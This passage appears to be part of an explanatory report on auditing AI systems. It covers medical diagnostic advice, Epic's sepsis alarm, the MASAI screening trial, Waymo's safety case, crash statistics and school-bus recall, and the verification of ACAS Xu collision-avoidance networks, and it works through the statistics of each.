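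When the advice was correct, lay people's accuracy rose by 13.4 points with the written explanation and 8.6 points with the opinion alone. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 points without it. Invented symptoms were rare in the explanations. More often, a real medical criterion, such as asymmetry, was applied to a mole that met it only partly or not visibly, which a reader without medical knowledge would find hard to detect.

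The physicians had a harder task, naming the disease from a much longer list, and wrong advice did not reduce their accuracy. Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. This makes the result weaker evidence of resilience than it seems. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did on the same task, which suggests that clinical experience matters.

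Radiologists started from a much higher level in a trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis. Accuracy was highest with the step-by-step format, at 12.2 points above that of the group without AI.

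Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice support this only weakly. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. With the ranked list, they followed its wrong first choice in 80% of such cases. So the list did harm, but the reasoning does not seem to have made radiologists better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. The step-by-step advice was also correct slightly more often than the plain advice (80% of cases versus 75%). The researchers still found an advantage for the reasoning after adjusting for this, but it disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

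Researchers have studied whether explanations increase trust far more than whether they improve safety. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* found 33 studies that measured whether explanations increased clinicians' trust, and in 24 of them they did. Only six studies measured safety, of which two found an improvement and two found harm. An auditor should not count greater trust in a product's favour, because trust helps patients only if it rises when the advice is right and falls when it is wrong.

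When people see an AI's advice may matter as much as the explanation that comes with it. In the skin experiments, both lay people and physicians did worse on cases with wrong advice if they saw the AI's opinion before forming their own. A hospital can have clinicians record a diagnosis before the software displays its own. Once the true diagnoses are available, auditors could then count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's diagnosis, and how often they did the reverse. A log that contains only final decisions, like the approval records in military targeting, doesn't show these changes.

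### The outside check of a sepsis alarm

Hospitals can put a product into wide use before anyone outside the company has made such counts. Epic, an American company that sells electronic health record software, offered a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters a great deal. A nurse who sees the model's alert cannot check it on the spot, because the alert is meant to come before the condition is obvious.

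*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what later happened to 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. "External validation" means that people other than the developer test the model on patients whose data the developer did not use to build it.

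The researchers first measured discrimination, or how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it. The usual measure is the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's model reached 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

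Staff do not see an area under the curve, however. They see an alert when the score passes a threshold. At the threshold that Wong and colleagues examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, about two-thirds. It caught the remaining 843. Staff would therefore have had to review

6,971 / 843 ≈ 8

patients with an alert for each true case. That may be tolerable for a disease that kills quickly, but a nurse who finds nothing wrong seven times out of eight will probably come to take the alerts less seriously.

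The figure of eight patients reviewed per true case would not hold in every hospital. If sepsis were twice as common and the model caught the same share of cases with the same false alarm rate, staff would review between four and five. An auditor should therefore recalculate the figure for each hospital that wants to use the model.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay without showing when it began, so an alert that came after doctors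 had already started treatment could count as a success. The Michigan definition seems better for a tool meant to give early warning. An auditor should choose the definition before seeing any results and then report how much the results change under another reasonable one.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, so the Michigan figures describe the older version. Local training may well improve the predictions, but it also means that two hospitals can run different models under the same product name, in which case a good result at one is weak evidence about the other.

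### The steps of a medical algorithmic audit

An average like the one from Michigan does not show which patients a model fails. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for finding them. It resembles a conventional safety audit of a chemical tank, except that the auditors cannot trace a failure to a line of code and have to look for patterns in the errors.

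Auditors of software that looks for hip fractures on X-rays would first establish who will use the software, on which patients, and what staff will do with its answer. A missed fracture is much more dangerous if staff send the patient home because the software found nothing than if a radiologist reads every image the same day.

The auditors then list whatever could contribute to an error, such as the training images, the diagnoses attached to them, the X-ray machine and the way staff read the display. For each possible error, they work out the likely consequence for a patient. They also collect records of how the developer built and tested the software. A list of the hospitals that supplied the training images, for example, may show that the software was never trained on images from a portable X-ray machine.

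The next step is testing, for which Liu and colleagues suggest three approaches. In exploratory error analysis, auditors review the cases the software got wrong and look for what they have in common. In subgroup testing, they calculate separate error rates for groups of patients on whom they suspect the software does worse, such as the very old or people with metal implants. In adversarial testing, they try to make the software fail, for instance with badly positioned or unusually dark images.

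Subgroups need their own figures because an overall figure can hide poor performance in a small group. Suppose the software finds 950 of 1,000 fractures, a sensitivity of 95%. If 40 of those fractures are in patients with an old metal implant and the software finds only 20 of them, its sensitivity for that group is 50%, yet excluding the group would raise the overall figure only to about 97%. Estimates from small groups are also uncertain. When the software finds 20 of 40 fractures, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. An auditor who tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about one to look bad by chance, so any weakness needs to be confirmed on new patients.

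Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a co-author of the audit procedure, and her colleagues audited a hip-fracture system and found problems before it reached patients. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reports that the system's sensitivity decreased at the operating point, the threshold the researchers had fixed in advance. The audit also found several "failure modes", conditions under which the system repeatedly failed. Knowing a failure mode is more useful to a hospital than knowing an average error rate, because the hospital can tell staff to ignore the software for those patients.

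Finally, the auditors recommend ways to reduce the harm, and monitoring continues after the software goes into use. Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share this work. Hospitals usually have to rely on developers to change the model, and developers may never hear about the errors that hospitals see.

The subgroup figures should cover clinicians using the software as well as the software alone. Xu and colleagues trained a model to perform about equally well on light and dark skin, and found that it roughly halved the gap in lay people's accuracy between the two skin tones. A model that was much less accurate on one skin tone could have widened that gap.

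### The Swedish screening trial

The most convincing way to evaluate a clinician and an AI together is to randomly assign patients to care with or without the AI. The MASAI trial in Sweden did this for breast cancer screening with 105,934 women, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

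Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. This is a good outcome measure for an audit because it does not rely on anyone's reading of the original mammogram. If both the software and the radiologist miss a cancer, it can still be found when the woman notices a lump.

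The trial found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Its formal conclusion was that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Some reports went further, including ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, which reports that AI reduced diagnoses in the following years by 12%. But with about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. A rough calculation gives a 95% range from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

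Other results favour the AI more clearly. The AI group's sensitivity was significantly higher than the control group's 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Earlier analyses found that with AI, radiologists had 44% less reading work and detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

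These results are compatible with the British experiment in which radiologists overlooked cancers that the software had missed. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the software marks 90 of the tumours. Without the software, radiologists might find 68 of those 90 and 7 of the other 10, or 75 in all. With it, they might find 77 of the 90 but only 4 of the other 10. They would then find 81 cancers, 6 more than without the software, even though they caught fewer of those it missed.

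The gain depends on how many tumours the software marks. If an update or a new X-ray machine caused the software to mark 70 tumours instead of 90, and the radiologists behaved as before, they would find about 60 of the marked tumours and 12 of the 30 unmarked ones, for a total of about 72. That is fewer than they would have found alone. The radiologists might not notice the change, because nothing on the screen would show it. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, raised this danger in an editorial on the British study. Hall reports that she advised each institution to test its AI regularly on a separate set of cases that represent its own patients.

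MASAI therefore supports a claim only about one arrangement, with particular software, thresholds and Swedish radiologists. It does not establish that those radiologists would catch the software's errors, and a hospital that let the software clear low-risk mammograms with no human reader would need new evidence. Within those limits, it gives an auditor a direct measurement of how patients fared at the natural rate of cancers and errors, which no experiment with planted errors can provide.

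### Limits of later outcomes

Developers change their products while researchers wait for outcomes. The MASAI trial's first safety results appeared in 2023 and its interval-cancer results in January 2026. A hospital that buys the software now may get a version that the trial did not test. An auditor can compare the new version with the old one on stored mammograms with known outcomes, but cannot learn from them how radiologists will react to the new display.

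Hospitals do biopsies on people whose scans look suspicious and send the others home, so some patients' true diagnoses are never known. Suppose 100 patients have cancer, the software flags 70, and the hospital investigates only those. If the other 30 are later diagnosed elsewhere, the hospital's records contain 70 cancers, all flagged, and the software appears to have missed none. Linking the records to a regional or national cancer registry would correct much of this error. Where no registry exists, auditors can call back a random sample of the patients who were not investigated. They should also report how many patients they could not trace, because people who move away or cannot afford to return may differ from those who stay.

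Treatment can also change the outcome that the auditor uses as ground truth. If a sepsis alert is correct and a doctor gives antibiotics early enough, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert will look like a false alarm in the records. Suppose 100 alerts are correct and early treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of the patients. An auditor would count only 60 alerts as correct, and the model would look less accurate as staff prevented more cases. A partial solution is to run the model silently for a few months, recording its scores without displaying them, so that its alerts cannot influence treatment. Doctors may still prevent some cases by treating patients on their own judgement.

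In cancer screening, a biopsy can confirm a tumour without establishing that finding it helped the patient. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and surgery for one harms the woman even though the software correctly detected cancer. Finding 29% more cancers therefore does not by itself show a benefit. A fall in interval cancers, which become apparent between screenings, would be better evidence, but even among more than 100,000 women there were too few of them to settle the question.

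## Driverless cars: auditing a safety argument and counting crashes

Crashes, like the cancers a radiologist misses, are usually discovered afterwards, so auditors of driverless cars can count them. But they can't review each driving decision, and nobody sits at the wheel to correct mistakes. In October 2025 the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove about two million miles a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 80,000 hours of driving a week, and it would take 2,000 people working 40-hour weeks to watch it all in real time.

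Even a single decision caught on video can remain in dispute. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a girl who had run into the road near her primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given the children and double-parked vehicles around it (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The car may have been going too fast for that street even if Waymo is right about the braking.

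Auditors therefore examine the company's safety case, its argument that the cars are safe enough, and the record of crashes.

### How Waymo builds its safety case

In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and other Waymo staff describe the company's method for arguing that its service is safe. The main claim is that the ride-hailing service poses no unreasonable risk. This claim covers the whole service, including dispatch, roadside help and the remote staff who respond to requests from the cars.

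Under this claim, Waymo sorts hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by a sensor's position. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as getting too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards are all the others, such as an intruder getting into a car.

For each hazard, Waymo's engineers trace a chain of events that could end in harm. Near a stopped school bus, for example, an unusual traffic situation might cause the car to move off too early. Harm follows only if a child is crossing at that moment and neither the car nor the child avoids the collision. Engineers can measure risk at any link in the chain. Favarò and colleagues call crash counts a lagging indicator because crashes come at the end of the chain. Engineers could detect the risk sooner by counting how often cars move off too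 early.

The engineers then set acceptance criteria, which are targets that the risk has to meet. For behavioural hazards, they classify each criterion by five attributes:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car starts a conflict or responds to one that somebody else started
- whether the criterion concerns obeying the law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the car is working normally or with degraded equipment
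- whether the criterion can judge a single event or only an average over many

An auditor can use this scheme to look for gaps. For example, driving past a stopped school bus could kill a child, the car starts the conflict, the law forbids it, and it can happen with all equipment working. If Waymo had no criterion for that combination, its safety case would be incomplete.

Finally, Waymo checks whether the argument holds together, whether the evidence for each claim is credible, and whether staff apply the methods as written. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that builders assemble safety cases afterwards from favourable evidence, and they hope that publishing their approach will counter it. Publication does so only in part, since they describe their work as "a methods paper, not a results paper". Outsiders can judge whether Waymo's categories make sense, but they would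 need the safety case itself to see whether the cars met the targets.

### What TÜV SÜD audited

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has seen more of Waymo's safety case than the public has. In an announcement carried by CleanTechnica (2025) on 13 November 2025, Waymo said that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme over "several months". TÜV SÜD had earlier reviewed how Waymo works with police and fire crews, according to Waymo (2024).

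For the safety case programme, the auditors read Waymo's policies on how staff write claims, find evidence and manage the process. They also interviewed employees to check that staff followed these policies. The auditors concluded that the programme followed all the guidance on assessing safety cases in a best-practice document from AVSC, an industry consortium. They also concluded that it satisfied ISO 15026-2, an international standard for the structure and contents of safety cases.

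A Waymo car in an unusual situation can send a question to a remote employee, and its software takes the answer into account. The auditors examined the training and working practices for this remote assistance and spent several days watching the operation on site. TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed AVSC's guidance on remote assistance.

Waymo's announcement gives these conclusions but not the number of interviews, the dates of the work or any weaknesses the auditors found. It doesn't mention any test of a car or any particular version of the driving software. The auditors' work resembles what IEC 61508 calls a functional safety audit, which covers procedures, more than a functional safety assessment of the cars themselves.

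Suppose Waymo's policy requires every claim to have test evidence and a named employee responsible for it. An auditor could check 50 claims, find both for each, and rightly conclude that the company follows its policy. If one of those claims was that the car stays stopped for a school bus, the auditor would still not know whether that was true of the software on the road that week. Someone certifying the vehicle would have to determine whether it was true of a particular version, using that version's test results or new tests.

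Waymo wrote that the remote assistance audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence", but an audit against a best-practice document cannot show that much. The audits are still useful evidence about Waymo's processes, because independent auditors read internal documents and questioned staff, which no outside researcher could have done.

### How many miles without a failure are enough

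The alternative to examining the argument is to let the cars drive and see what happens. The mathematics is simple if every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a failure, independently of the others. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

To find the 95% upper bound, we look for the failure rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives

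*p* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

This is the same bound that applies to a random sample of outputs without errors. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the year they used for comparison, so showing that driverless cars are no worse requires

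*n* = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than bounding it. The margin of error on a count of *k* deaths, as a share of the count, is roughly 1.96/√*k*, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

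### Why testing alone falls short

Software engineers faced this problem long before in aviation, where a common target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate with a single test system would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody could demonstrate such low rates by testing.

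They also considered whether several programs written by separate teams could get around the limit. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Showing that the programs fail independently would take as much testing as showing their combined failure rate directly.

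Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for *t* hours without failing, and an assessor considered every failure rate equally plausible beforehand, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing thus has only an even chance of running for another thousand. Better prior evidence, such as a proof about the program or a good record with similar ones, would improve the odds, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify enough confidence in such evidence to support a claimed rate of one failure in a billion hours.

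Cars have a much easier target. The human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation is equivalent to one death in about 3.7 million hours of driving at 25 miles an hour, and a fleet of thousands of cars can drive that many hours in a few years. But the fleet has to do this on public roads, so much of the evidence that the cars are safe enough comes after the company has put them into service.

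The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the same system drives every mile. Waymo updates its software regularly, and an update may add a new failure rate *d* to the old one. If the old version drove *n* miles and the new one has driven *m*, both without a failure, only the new miles limit *d*, and the bound is 3/*m*. With 100 million old miles and two million new ones, the bound on the old failure rate is 0.03 per million miles, and the bound on *d* is 1.5 per million, 50 times higher.

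A developer could reply that most updates change little, so discarding all the earlier mileage is too strict. That seems right, but counting those miles then depends on an argument that the particular update did not affect safety. Somebody has to check that argument for every release, however many miles the earlier versions have driven.

A change in where the cars drive has the same effect. In November 2025 California's vehicle regulator let Waymo extend its service to more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, and add a new vehicle model, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The stated operating conditions for its cars there include freeways and all speed limits. In 2026 Waymo recalled software because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA also describes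 a recall of cars that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. An auditor would learn little about either fault from millions of miles driven on city streets.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo itself publishes the largest crash comparison. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

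The human crash rates come from police reports and estimates of the miles people drove in the same areas. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human rate of injury crashes, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of such crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

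The mileage provides much stronger evidence about common crashes than about rare ones. The table compares Waymo's record with the human benchmark. For deaths, the benchmark is RAND's national figure, because Waymo gives none. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule.

| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Expected from human drivers in 271.3 million miles | Waymo's total | Miles without such a crash needed to show a lower rate |
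|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | about 1,020 | about 180 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | about 440 | about 80 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | about 58 | about 3 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | about 3 | at least 1 | 275 million |

Chance does not plausibly explain the difference for injuries of any kind. Even for serious injuries, a count of 3 has a 95% range of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the advantage would disappear only if the human benchmark were more than six times too high.

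Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, a French report on these figures, notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's number assumes no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo car seems not to have caused this crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include it. One death raises the upper bound on the death rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of miles driven. For 271.3 million miles, that is 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. The human rate RAND uses also covers rural roads and freeways, so it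 is a poor match for city driving.

Results for single cities can look more certain than they are. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

### The insurers' study and other criticisms

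Waymo's own staff chose the benchmark, so an outside analysis is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The comparison includes only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

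To make that selection, the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that only 22% were serious enough, according to Carrier Management (2026). Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports that this works out to 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The study covers 2021 to 2024, so it does not measure how more recent software performs. It is also not fully independent of Waymo, because the crash descriptions come from the companies' own reports to NHTSA.

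The results also varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different kinds of crash over different years, so both may be right, but quoting only one is misleading.

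Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites some critics who say that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, so the drop in accidents mostly shows the benefits of automatic emergency braking. Comparing Waymo's cars with new human-driven cars would be a fairer test of whether the software drives better than people. But automatic braking mainly stops a car from running into the one ahead, so it probably explains only part of the 96% reduction at intersections, the biggest that Waymo reports for injury crashes between vehicles.

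Clubic adds that the cars often travel empty between trips. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury count even if the driving is no safer. But airbag deployments depend less on the number of passengers, and Waymo reports the same 82% reduction for them.

Infobae also mentions that federal records list 797 crashes involving Waymo's cars in six months. Those records include any physical contact, and Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported vehicle collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. A raw total is therefore no better a measure of safety than a selected total.

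Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that public dashboards of totals can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases. Waymo's record in Atlanta and Austin supports his point. Its cars repeatedly drove past school buses illegally but hit no one, so the crash comparison doesn't include these violations.

### The stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and other traffic has to wait. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive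 on.

This was a systematic fault, present in every car with that release. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles the month before, but those miles could not have revealed the fault because it came with a later release. The old feature and the new prediction method could each have looked safe on its own.

The order of events matters for judging TÜV SÜD's audits.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software, which most cars receive in mid-September |
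| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case; a car also drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October 2025 | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| By 13 November 2025 | Waymo announces TÜV SÜD's audits |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
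| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin after a remote employee's wrong answer |
| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, announces an inquiry |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

Waymo knew about the fault when it announced the audits but did not mention it in the announcement. The auditors had worked for several months, so they probably started before most cars had the faulty software. It is unclear whether they finished before anyone noticed the fault.

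Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. At about two million miles a week, the cars drove very roughly 16 million miles in the two months or so that the release was in wide use, which gives 0.75 citations per million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, about four million miles would have been enough for a 95% chance of at least one citation. The fault was therefore common enough to show up in road driving, and the fleet covered four million miles in two weeks, but that driving exposed children at bus stops to the fault.

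Waymo's cars kept passing school buses improperly after a software update meant to stop them. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district wrote to NHTSA about 19 incidents, five of which happened after Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated the software. Waymo didn't finish the update until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five incidents may not have received it yet. But by late January the district had documented 23 incidents, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four violations since the update.

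Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA later found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The new query covers 2,895 vehicles and is not a finding that the fix was inadequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The period after the fix is much longer than the two months before it, so most incidents could fall in it even if cars passed buses less often per mile. Still, the later incidents suggest that the fix left at least one other cause in place.

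Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News he was confident that the company's cars did better around school buses than human drivers. He said people in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year before the district reduced the number. That would be about 5,000 in half a school year, compared with 23 for Waymo. Waymo's cars would have done better than people only if they accounted for more than about 0.5% of all encounters with stopped school buses in the city. Peña mentioned thousands of encounters a week across the United States but gave no figure for Austin, so outsiders cannot check his claim, though it may be true.

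### A wrong answer from a remote employee

The best-documented incident after the fix had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

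Five human drivers made the same mistake and passed the bus. The other cars that kept moving may have misled the employee, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Human oversight made the outcome worse in this case, because the car had stopped correctly before it contacted the employee.

The employee in Novi, unlike the officers who approve military targets, answered a question whose right answer anyone could have found in the bus's camera footage. An auditor can therefore measure how often remote employees are wrong.

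### What a programme audit could have caught

TÜV SÜD was unlikely to find the fault in the August release by reading policies and interviewing staff. It could have caught a weakness in how Waymo handles changes, if there was one. An auditor could pick a recent software update at random, list the safety claims it might affect, and check which tests Waymo repeated before releasing it. If the update changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, the list should include staying stopped for a school bus.

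This exercise would have revealed a gap in testing if Waymo had no test that simulated a bus stop from beginning to end. But if Waymo had such a test and the August release passed it, the auditor would have seen only a good result. The recall filing doesn't show which was the case. An auditor would learn more by adding new test scenarios, such as a bus on a side street or a line of cars waiting behind, than by confirming that the software had passed the old ones.

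The auditors could also have examined how quickly Waymo acts on a known danger. Waymo took 38 days from the first recorded case to decide to send out a fix, and another 18 to install it on every car. Waymo can restrict its service at certain times of day or around certain road features, according to its California filing. It later restricted freeway driving because of the construction zones, but it refused when Austin's schools asked it to stop operating during school bus hours, according to CBS News. In a programme audit, the auditors could have asked for Waymo's written rule for when to restrict its cars. Without such a rule, the company decides under commercial pressure each time.

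The audit of remote assistance had the best chance of catching a problem like the one on 12 January. TÜV SÜD watched employees at work for several days, but a rare error could easily not occur in that time. A better test would show them recorded traffic scenes with known answers, mixed in with their ordinary questions. If they answered 300 questions about school buses without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on their error rate would be 1%. If the cars sent 5,000 such questions a year, that bound would still allow 50 wrong answers.

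The test should cover busy periods too, because remote employees who answer well on a quiet day may do worse when many cars send requests at once. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened signals in San Francisco, and Waymo told the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point that day.

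Waymo says that its software does not rely solely on a remote employee's answer. An auditor could test this in a simulator, without waiting for another mistake on the road. The auditor would show the software a bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out, give it the answer "No", and count how often the car drives on.

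## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs and run-time monitors

An auditor who tests a driverless car in a simulator learns only about the scenarios tested. If a neural network is small enough, formal verification can sometimes prove that a claim about it holds for every input in a stated range. Researchers have tried this on experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Where no proof is possible, a run-time monitor can still overrule the system while it is in use.

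### What the networks do

ACAS Xu picks its advice from a lookup table, which lists an action for each combination of sensor measurements. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers could replace it with 45 small neural networks that take up less than three megabytes in total.

The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. Each combination of nine values for the time and five for the previous advice has its own network, so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. Each network scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second),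 and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider such testing insufficient for a network, because its inputs are continuous and it may give bad advice for an input that lies between two that passed.

One of the claims they set out to prove is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. They defined this situation by

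1,500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*₁ ≥ 980, *v*₂ ≥ 960.

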